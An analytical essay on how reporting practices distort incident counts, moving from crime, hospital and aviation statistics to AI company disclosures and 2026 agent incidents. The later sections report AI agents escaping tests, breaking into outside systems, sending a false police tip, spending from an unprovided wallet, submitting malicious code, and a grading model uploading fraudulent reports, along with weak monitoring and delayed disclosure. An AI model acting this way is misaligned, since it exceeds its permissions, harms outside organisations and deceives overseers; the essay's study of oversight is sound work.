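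Sweden also counts repeated offences separately. If a woman reports that her husband raped her once a week for a year, the Swedish figures rise by 52, while those of many other countries rise by one. Attempts usually go into the same total as completed crimes, as Brå explains in its guide to the statistics. These practices also affect the figures for other offences. Brå's *How common is rape in Sweden compared to other European countries* (2011) cites them as background to Sweden's registering ten times as many assaults as Greece.

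In Brå's *Difficult to compare rape statistics in European countries* (2020), Holmberg and Lewenhagen recalculated the Swedish figures as if Sweden had German law and counting rules. The number of reported rapes fell by three quarters, which put Sweden around the middle of the European table. The official share of rapes solved by police in 2017 was 80% in Germany and 11% in Sweden, partly because some countries count a case as solved once they have a suspect, while Sweden requires a prosecution. After similar adjustments, the average for 2013 to 2017 was 7% in both countries.

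Even after the adjustment, Sweden had more reported rapes than Spain, Portugal, Poland or Greece. A 2012 European survey of women found a similar pattern. In Sweden, 11% of women said someone had raped them since they were 15, about the same as in much of north-western Europe. The figures in southern Europe were generally lower, and Croatia's was 3%.

Rape may be more common in Sweden than in southern Europe, but Holmberg and Lewenhagen point out that Swedish women may also be more willing to tell an interviewer about a rape and more likely to recognise it as a crime. Sweden ranks high on trust in the courts, gender equality and rejection of myths about rape, all of which tend to go with higher reporting. A victim survey doesn't depend on reports to the police, but it still depends on victims saying what happened. If the same culture affects both police and survey counts, their agreement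 is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems.

Changes in the law also make figures from different years hard to compare. In 2005, Sweden began to class some acts of sexual exploitation as rape. Over the next few years, recorded exploitation and coercion fell while recorded rape rose, according to Brå's *Sexual offences*. In 2018, Sweden based the offence of rape on the absence of consent and added a new crime of negligent rape (Holmberg, 2025, *Renewed follow-up of the 2018 amendments to Swedish rape legislation*). Recorded rape in the EU as a whole rose by 7% in 2024 (Trindade Pereira, 2026), while the EU was pressing for a consent-based definition. If more countries adopt one, their figures will probably rise further even if nobody's behaviour changes.

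AI incident databases also have to define what counts as one incident. If one country's editors recorded the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a single incident and another's recorded a separate incident for each family, the second country would appear to have thousands of times as many incidents, even if people in both countries were equally willing to report.

### Nursing teams and English hospitals

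Comparisons between organisations in the same country avoid most differences in law. The best-known is Amy Edmondson's study of drug errors in hospital units. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer mistakes. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which summarises her 1996 paper, reports that she found more errors on record in those units.

Edmondson compared eight units from two American teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts and visiting the units every day, and by collecting confidential reports from staff. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more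 detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

Two further results suggest that the well-led units were better at reporting errors rather than worse at giving drugs. Errors known only because somebody reported them had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. Errors that the investigators also found in the charts had a correlation of only 0.31, which could easily be chance. Drug reactions that involved no human error had no clear relation to leadership. If the well-led units had treated sicker patients or given more drugs, those reactions should have been more common there too.

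A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey results, watched the units at work and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place. In the most open unit, the nurse manager thought it essential not to punish people for errors. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial".

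Eight units is a very small sample, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 is uncertain. A direct survey measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with detected errors, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also stated that the data could not show whether the open units made fewer mistakes. The data support the narrower conclusion that a unit's leadership affects how many of its errors become known.

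A much larger study, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015), found almost no link between reporting and safety. It used England's national reporting system, to which acute hospitals had sent almost 5.9 million incident reports in a decade. The hospitals sent about 67,000 reports in the first three years, 2003 to 2005, but by 2013 they were sending nearly 1.1 million a year, an increase too large to be explained by hospitals becoming more dangerous.

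The researchers compared hospital organisations using data for 2011, when the median was 5.9 reports per 100 admissions. They expected the better hospitals to report more. But the reporting rate had almost no correlation (−0.01) with one of their measures, the official mortality index, which compares the number of patients who die with the number expected from their age and illnesses. The correlation between the reporting rate and patients' ratings of their care was 0.09, which was not significant either.

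Staff views on reporting mattered a little more. Hospitals had higher reporting rates if their staff said that management encouraged reports (correlation 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23) and gave feedback on the changes that followed (0.20). Rates were lower if staff said that the hospital punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The reporting rate was also related to whether staff said they had reported an incident in the past month (0.18), but not clearly to whether they said they had seen one (0.09). The number of reports therefore reflected staff's willingness to report better than it reflected how many incidents they saw, although all of these correlations are weak and most of the variation between hospitals remains unexplained.

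The study's abstract describes fewer legal claims at hospitals that reported more incidents, but its tables show no significant link between claims and total reports, and a positive link between claims and reports of actual harm. Staff may document a harm more carefully when they expect the patient to sue.

Reporting may still be related to safety despite the lack of a link with mortality, because the mortality index is a poor guide to avoidable deaths. An earlier study of patient files had found that the national system picked up only about 5% of harmful errors, so differences in reporting could easily hide differences in safety. The regulator of English hospitals was already considering reporting rates in its assessments, but Howell and colleagues advised against using the rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

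### Danish air traffic control before and after 2001

All of these comparisons involve different people, who may differ in ways that nobody measured. In Denmark, one group, air traffic controllers, can be followed through a change in the reporting rules. In 2000, people in Danish aviation worried that controllers were not reporting losses of separation, which occur when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. A controller who reported one risked punishment, and the press could obtain the report. The chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on national television, and parliament took it up.

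The new law came into force in August 2001, according to *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented at a conference of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Reporting became compulsory, and the authorities could no longer prosecute people on the basis of their own reports or disclose what was in them. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), controllers had to report within 72 hours, and the protection did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who failed to report or broke the promise of confidentiality could be fined.

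Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. According to the same source, reports of losses of separation, the most serious type of event, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Those reports roughly tripled while the total grew 65-fold, a difference that accounts of the reform often leave out.

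Most of the new reports therefore concerned events that controllers had rarely reported before. The regulator had issued a long list of events they now had to report, including radio and radar failures, departures from procedure and aircraft that strayed from their clearance. Much of the 65-fold increase came from these broader requirements, so the increase is a poor measure of how much fear had suppressed reporting.

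The figures for losses of separation are more useful because controllers were reporting them both before and after the reform. If the true number was the same in both years, and controllers reported every one after the reform, they had previously reported between 30% and 38% of them (15 ÷ 50 and 15 ÷ 40). If they still did not report some afterwards, the earlier share was lower. An independent count from radar recordings would have tested whether the true number had changed, but Denmark's paper for ICAO does not include one.

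It is also impossible to tell which part of the reform caused the increase in controllers' reports. Controllers gained protection, but they also faced a fine for not reporting, and they had a simple electronic form and a new team of six investigators and recording specialists who answered every report. Reports from pilots, who already had their own reporting scheme, rose by more than 75%, a substantial increase but much smaller than the one in air traffic control.

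A Dutch case gives better evidence about the effect of fear. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and a court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon wrote in the aviation magazine Flight International that controllers' incident reports fell by half afterwards. The prosecution did not change what controllers had to report or how, so fear is the most likely explanation. Actual incidents could also have fallen if controllers became more careful, but probably not by half.

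Other organisations have had experiences similar to Denmark's. According to *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, every system that switched to confidentiality saw a huge increase in people's willingness to report. But the evidence for that willingness is the number of reports, which would also rise if there were more incidents or a longer list of things to report.

### When a high count is a good sign

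An airline will receive more reports if its engines begin to fail, so an increase in reporting isn't always a good sign. GAIN Working Group E went too far when it concluded from cases like Denmark's that "any increase in such reporting should be seen as a healthy safety indicator".

If hospital A harms patients half as often as hospital B, A will have the higher count only if its staff report more than twice as large a share of the harms. Even with large differences in reporting, the more dangerous organisations would still tend to have higher counts if openness were unrelated to safety, though there would be many exceptions. A high count generally indicates safety only if safer organisations are also more open, by enough to outweigh the smaller number of harms they have to report.

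That may be true in some places. People can fix a fault only if they know about it, and Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that leaders who encourage staff to bring errors into the open can greatly reduce mistakes in the long run. But the English hospitals are the best large test, and there the count was almost useless as a sign of either good or poor safety, so a regulator would have had little reason to reward or punish hospitals for high counts.

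What a high count means depends heavily on the type of event. Near misses and minor faults usually stay hidden unless somebody chooses to report them, so a large number of them is strong evidence of openness. It is particularly encouraging when total reports rise while severe ones fall, as happened at British Airways in the 1990s. Deaths and court cases tend to become known whether or not the organisation wants them to, so a large number of those is a bad sign. Even in the English data, hospitals with worse mortality reported slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.16, on the border of statistical significance), although they did not report more incidents overall.

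A rise in reports is also a bad sign if an independent count rises with it, for example if Danish controllers file twice as many reports next year and radar recordings show twice as many losses of separation.

### Two AI companies, 20 incidents and none

The same reasoning applies to AI companies. Imagine two firms, A and B, with equal exposure: each has 50 million people using a similar chatbot for similar purposes. In one year, A publishes 20 incidents in which its chatbot harmed someone, and B publishes none. These counts don't show which firm is safer. A newspaper that ranked the firms by published incidents would choose B, and someone who values openness might choose A, but each of the following situations fits the counts equally well.

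| | Harms that happened | Share that the firm publishes | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is open and fairly safe | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| A is dangerous and publishes little | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| B is safe | 0 | Any | 0 |
| B is dangerous and publishes nothing | 400 | 0% | 0 |

A's list sets a minimum for the number of harms A had. What B's empty list means depends on how B decides what to publish. If B publishes each harm with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that 30 harms would all go unpublished is about 4% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so an empty list would be good evidence that B had fewer than about 30. If the probability is only 1%, an empty list is good evidence only that B had fewer than about 300. If B's lawyers have decided never to publish anything, the empty list is compatible with any number of harms.

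The easiest way to learn more is to look at the 20 entries. If A's own staff found most of the incidents, and many are mild, A is evidently looking for incidents and willing to disclose them. If nearly all are serious cases that journalists or victims' lawyers had already made public, A may be publishing only what it can no longer hide, and there could be many more.

Outsiders' discoveries can also test both firms' records. Suppose lawsuits and press investigations uncover ten serious incidents at each firm, of which A had already published eight and B none. B's empty record would then reflect its reporting policy and could not count in its favour. If outsiders had searched equally hard at both firms and found nothing at B, its empty record would be more believable. But they may search harder at A, because a firm that publishes its failures gives journalists more to follow up.

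B may also be unaware of its failures, like a carmaker whose vehicles do not transmit crash data. It may keep few records or employ nobody to read complaints. An outsider would want to know who at each firm looks for incidents, what written rule determines which ones it publishes, and what happens to an employee who reports one. An anonymous survey could use the two questions from the English hospitals. If a third of B's safety staff had seen a harmful failure in the past month but hardly any had reported one, the underreporting would be starting inside the firm.

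The most direct test is to have the same reviewers apply one definition to a random sample of conversations from each firm. If they read 100,000 from each and found 40 dangerous answers from A's chatbot and 120 from B's, then B's would be giving dangerous answers about three times as often, whatever the two firms had published. Like any review of chat logs, this would measure bad answers better than actual harm.

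A might also be both open and dangerous. If the following year's list includes several harms from faults that A said it had fixed, its honesty is welcome but has not made its users safer.

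## What companies disclose, and how the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Like the two imaginary firms in that example, real AI companies decide what to disclose about their failures in reports to investors, on their own websites and in messages to governments. Reports to investors are the easiest to study in bulk, because American law requires them and anyone can read them.

### What companies tell their investors

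Companies whose shares trade in the United States must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell the shares. In 2023, 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk, and by 2025, 72% did.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether these warnings match what went wrong. They compared their 9,001 incidents from the three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could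 check each filing for the incident's risk type.

| Where the incident's risk type appeared | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the filings before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| In neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures, in which a system breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned that type of risk both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or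 after the changes.

The reason is probably that the duty to disclose protects shareholders, and harm to others matters to them only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost sales for the company. Tesla's investors have an obvious interest in crashes, and Tesla had already disclosed the type of risk involved in 93% of its incidents. A Turkish newspaper that loses its readers has no obvious claim against Google, and the readers have even less of one. When companies do warn of system failures in their filings, they often present themselves as the victim. In 245 of 383 disclosed incidents of this kind, the relevant passages named nobody else who might be harmed.

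A company's size also affects what it discloses. A $10 million settlement would be 5% of a $200 million annual profit, but 0.01% of a $100 billion one. This may be why Amazon had disclosed the type of risk beforehand for only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72.

A company that warns of many risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By luck alone, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. They actually warned of 62% and 1%, so they left out social harms far more often than chance would explain.

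Warning about a type of risk is also different from reporting an incident. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a separate study by Chincholikar and Chawla, which looked for incidents in company filings and found that companies had specifically disclosed 1.3% of them.

The share of incidents whose risk type appeared in neither filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies mostly added the new warnings after ChatGPT's release, whether or not they had had incidents themselves, so the fall is not a sign of growing candour. Companies began to disclose a type of risk on 972 occasions, and only 6% of these came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

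American law gives companies some reason to keep their warnings vague. Shareholders generally cannot sue over a pure omission, although the SEC can act on one. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened may be misleading investors. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk after it had happened.

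Because the study matched by risk type, it counted even very general warnings as disclosure. The sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" in a Microsoft filing counted for a case in which the Bing chatbot made things up, and almost half of the valid matches in a sample rested on general sentences like this. A stricter test would have found even less disclosure. The 2% figure for social harms, however, may be too low, because it depends on fairly narrow categories. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social harms missing from the filings fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem.

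The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Every incident came from a public database, so the 1.7% is the share of publicly known incidents that companies reported to investors. It does not show how many failures only the companies know about.

### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

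Research on cyberattacks comes closer to answering that question, because outsiders sometimes expose an attack that a company has concealed. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but others later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month outsiders revealed a withheld one.

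Amir and colleagues conclude that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, which would make the withheld attacks look more severe than they were. The data omit attacks that nobody discovered, so the study could not count those directly.

The two figures help explain why companies may be tempted to stay silent. Suppose the same attack would cost a company 0.7% of its value if it disclosed the attack and 3.6% if outsiders exposed it. Silence is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below about 19% (0.7 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.19). If the withheld attacks were worse to begin with, disclosing them would have cost more than 0.7%, and silence would be cheaper even at higher chances of exposure.

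If investors already think a company has probably been attacked, its share price reflects part of the damage, so the company loses less by confirming the attack. Amir and colleagues estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that one has happened. That estimate comes from a model of how managers and investors behave, so it is less certain than the share price figures.

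### Hugging Face and the German wiki

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web, writing software and using online services. In 2026, agents from several AI companies did things nobody had asked them to do, often while the companies were still testing them. In the most prominent case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

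Hugging Face revealed the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Five days later, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement that it had come from OpenAI's models. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion itself, but it needed OpenAI to complete the attribution. Until then, anyone relying on Hugging Face's announcement could have recorded a break-in, but not a failure of OpenAI's models.

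Other companies then looked at their own tests. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to different organisations, as PBS reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case within days. The three companies' disclosures therefore arrived almost together, although their agents had not necessarily misbehaved at the same time. A chart of incidents by date of publication would show a sudden rise, at least partly because one company's announcement prompted another to search.

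OpenAI was less forthcoming about another case. Its agents had written to outside websites, including DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 of the agents' posts there. They had reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks.

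In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour, especially when it did not look like a traditional security incident. Hospital staff also fail to report many events because they do not think of them as reportable, so the explanation is plausible up to a point. But OpenAI had already published its account of the Hugging Face case, so it knew that people outside the company cared about agents that escaped their tests.

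### The Medicare portal, day by day

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them chronologically. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs.

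OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tips from the public. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, but the news did not reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials until 19 September.

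*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that by 24 September the government had made the case public and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had criticised OpenAI's response. The public therefore learned of the breach about 14 weeks after it happened. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce it before they were ready, which presumably gave them a reason to move faster.

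Most of the delay came before anyone in Australia could have acted. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident in its own records and then at least 29 days to send the email. Another nine days passed within the government before the prime minister's office heard. A company may have good reason to spend time checking what its agent did, but the published timeline does not explain why OpenAI took a month.

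### OpenAI's 19 published cases

After the wiki episode, OpenAI began to publish cases under a new disclosure framework. In mid-September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported on six of them in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. At the time, the company was also introducing a new internal process for staff to report safety issues. By 16 October, the list had grown to 19, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

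The earliest case was from January and the most recent from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered and disclosed them only months later. All four cases it added in October had happened in June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. One agent had downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Another had made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

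OpenAI chose these cases because they were examples of misalignment, meaning that a model ignored its instructions or did something its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted. A case could meet this test without causing harm. In the case of 6 October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Unless this caused harm, most of the public databases would treat it as a hazard or leave it out. Anyone counting AI incidents should therefore check each of the 19 cases before including it.

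The large number of incidents from May and June may partly reflect the delay before incidents become public, so those were not necessarily the worst months. Suppose ten incidents happen every month and each is equally likely to become public one, two, three, four or five months later. At the end of October, a reader would see all ten from May, eight from June, six from July, four from August, two from September and none from October. Incidents would appear to fall steadily even though the same number happened each month.

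### Anthropic's visa forms and a British test

Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. In May and August, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but used the real website (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the case to the government.

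Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed that another of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, but without Anthropic's message they might never have learned that the tip came from an AI system. A dubious tip from an AI system looks much like one from a person, whereas a break-in at a technology company leaves traces that its security staff are trained to find.

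In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents with instructions to attack simulated networks, and some of them went beyond the simulation. OpenAI said the test led to 19 events, two involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another lab, which it did not name. The institute's own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and that no harm resulted.

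Someone who read only OpenAI's page would get a very incomplete impression of this test, because a provider naturally describes what its own model did. The institute had the records for all of the models, so it was in a much better position to compare them. But it had turned on internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' abilities, so the results do not show how often the same models would behave this way in ordinary use.

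### Two official answers to the Hugging Face case

Officials in different places treated the same event differently. OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the case was reportable under EU law but that similar future cases may not be. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that officials in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, concluded that the case fell below the threshold in the state's AI safety law.

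If both authorities published yearly counts of serious AI incidents, this case could appear in the European count but not the Californian one.

OpenAI responded in August by asking California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed. It wanted the law to cover models in training and testing, but it proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would probably cover the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents. OpenAI may sincerely want more reporting, but its definition would probably leave out the wiki posts, the visa forms and the false police tip, since none of them seems to have exposed anyone's confidential information.

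After Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems, the White House said that AI developers must immediately disclose such events, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, but these had contributed little to what people knew. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out that the public had learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the organisations that agents had breached, and government evaluators.

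### Evidence that the public does not see

Even a company that publishes a lot chooses which examples to include. Anthropic produced an internal version and a public version of its August 2026 risk report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on whether Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions when the stakes are high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for this review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

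The reviewers' best guess was still that the main conclusion of Anthropic's report was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But the missing examples changed their opinion of the system that is supposed to catch misbehaving models, and that system largely determines which incidents Anthropic can find.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could not search for incidents that the company had missed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. The review shows that an outsider with access to the private evidence can reach a less favourable view of a company's monitoring, but one review of one company cannot establish that public evidence usually makes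 AI developers look better than they should.

Companies also withhold evidence for reasons other than embarrassment. In November, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and to describe in general terms what kinds were missing, so readers know they have less evidence than METR had.

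### What the cases reveal about delays

The dates in these accounts show separately how long a company took to discover what its agent did and how long it then took to tell the affected organisation.

| Case | Event to discovery by the AI company | Discovery to notifying those affected | Who first told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not known | Hugging Face had announced the intrusion itself | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
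| German wiki | Not known | Not known | Outside researchers |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | Australian government |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 67 to 96 days | Not known | OpenAI |
| False police tip | About two months | One or two weeks | Anthropic |

In the two cases where both delays are known, the companies seem to have taken longer to discover the incident than to tell anyone about it, so better monitoring would have shortened the delays more than a reporting deadline. A rule requiring companies to report within days of discovery would have shortened the Medicare delay by about a month. It would have made little difference to the police tip, because Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of that time.

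These are probably underestimates of the usual delay, because the table includes only cases that became public within five months. It leaves out any July incident that a company won't discover until next spring, and any that it discovered in August but has decided not to disclose.

The cases also suggest that whether an incident is noticed depends on who is affected. Hugging Face, a technology company, announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI came forward. Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its own systems from an email. Nobody was monitoring the wiki, which is presumably why 17,000 posts could accumulate there. If agents do the same to small businesses and charities, the resulting harms will be much less likely to enter the record than harms to well-staffed technology companies.

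These disclosures don't show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, but dividing the 19 published cases by that total wouldn't give a reliable rate, because nobody outside the company knows what fraction of cases the review caught or what fraction of those OpenAI published. If both fractions were, hypothetically, one in ten, there would have been 1,900 cases. Most of the runs were also tests or training exercises, which may differ a great deal from ordinary use.

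Comparing this year with next year will also be difficult, because OpenAI has changed two things at once. It says it now monitors all of its training and testing traffic for misalignment, which should raise the share of cases it finds. It has also blocked models from using the live internet during training and testing, which should give them fewer opportunities to cause harm outside the company.

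### Why companies speak up or stay silent

Candid reports can hurt the companies that publish them. Hoefer notes that a useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and that the same details would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. OpenAI and Anthropic both drew criticism from authorities that had apparently not noticed the incidents on their own. If the companies had said nothing, they might have avoided that criticism.

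Politicians also ask more questions of companies that disclose. On 10 August, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask when it had learned of its models' intrusions and whether it had found them only because it checked after OpenAI's disclosure. These are good questions, but a developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose and would have received no such letter.

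By October, OpenAI had a public page listing 19 cases, most of which it had found by going back through old runs. Nobody has searched the other companies' records in the same way and published the results. Ranking AI companies by their number of published cases will therefore tend to make the companies that search most diligently look worst.

Fear of exposure explains some of the disclosures. OpenAI confirmed its role in the Hugging Face case five days after the victim announced an intrusion, and it acknowledged the wiki case one day after outside researchers published their findings. In both cases, people outside the company already knew that something had happened. This fits the finding that companies disclose cyberattacks once investors suspect them, although two cases are too few to test it.

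The visa forms, the false police tip and many of OpenAI's 19 cases are harder to explain this way, because no outsider seems to have been close to discovering them. The companies may have wanted other developers to learn from their mistakes. They may also have expected more scrutiny after July, which would make being caught hiding something more damaging. This second motive would weaken if public attention moved elsewhere.

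Openness can also improve a company's position with people who look at more than the number of incidents it reports. In a later letter, the Office of Rep. Casar used OpenAI's conduct as a standard for Anthropic, which had explained less. OpenAI had published a full technical report, quarantined the model at the centre of its incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. The office asked whether Anthropic would do the same, and whether anyone had been responsible for reviewing the network logs of its tests.

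Investors may soon have more influence on what AI companies disclose. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and as a listed company it would have to warn shareholders about material risks. Judging by other companies' filings, it will probably warn that its models may behave in unintended ways, but it is much less likely to describe specific incidents, such as the one involving 20 visa forms.

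## Statistical corrections and the assumptions they need

Researchers can estimate what a record leaves out without waiting for companies to disclose more. A recorded count is the product of exposure, the harm rate and the reporting probability, so researchers cannot work out any of the three from the count alone. Statistical corrections add other information, such as usage figures, a second list of incidents, or several reports of the same event. Each correction also relies on assumptions, and if one is false, the corrected figure can be less accurate than the raw count.

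### Dividing harm by use

The simplest correction divides the growth in harm by the growth in exposure, much as comparisons of Waymo's cars with human drivers divide crashes by miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues used this correction to study chatbot conversations about self-harm. Very few such conversations reach a newspaper, so the researchers used the AIID's entries only as a minimum and estimated harm and exposure from usage figures.

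The researchers started with the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They took the roughly 18% of users who were American and divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic to estimate how many Americans used any chatbot in a given week. That number grew from about 34 million to 243 million. OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied this percentage to users of every chatbot.

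To estimate harm, the researchers multiplied the number of these conversations by the share in which the chatbot responded badly. They put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They inferred these percentages from figures OpenAI had published on how its models handled difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
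|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harm per relevant conversation therefore fell by about 44%. The paper inverts the ratio of the two growth factors, printing it as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is right for 1.7/3. Dividing the AIID entries by exposure would have given the opposite result, since entries per conversation doubled (6 ÷ 3 = 2). Adjusting for exposure does not correct for a change in the probability that an incident is reported.

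The researchers then allowed for errors in their estimates. They assumed that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, and they simulated many combinations. By their formulas, harm per conversation fell in about 82% of the simulations and rose in about 14%. They subtracted the smaller percentage from the larger and counted only the remainder, about 68%, towards a definite answer. This gave 58.6% for "mitigating" (use grew and harm per use fell), 9.8% for "escalating" (both grew) and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, lower than the 82% of simulations in which harm per conversation fell.

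The simulation treats the four estimates as independent, but the harm figures are the exposure figures multiplied by a percentage. An error in the number of users would therefore largely cancel out when one is divided by the other. The fall from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from what OpenAI published about its own models.

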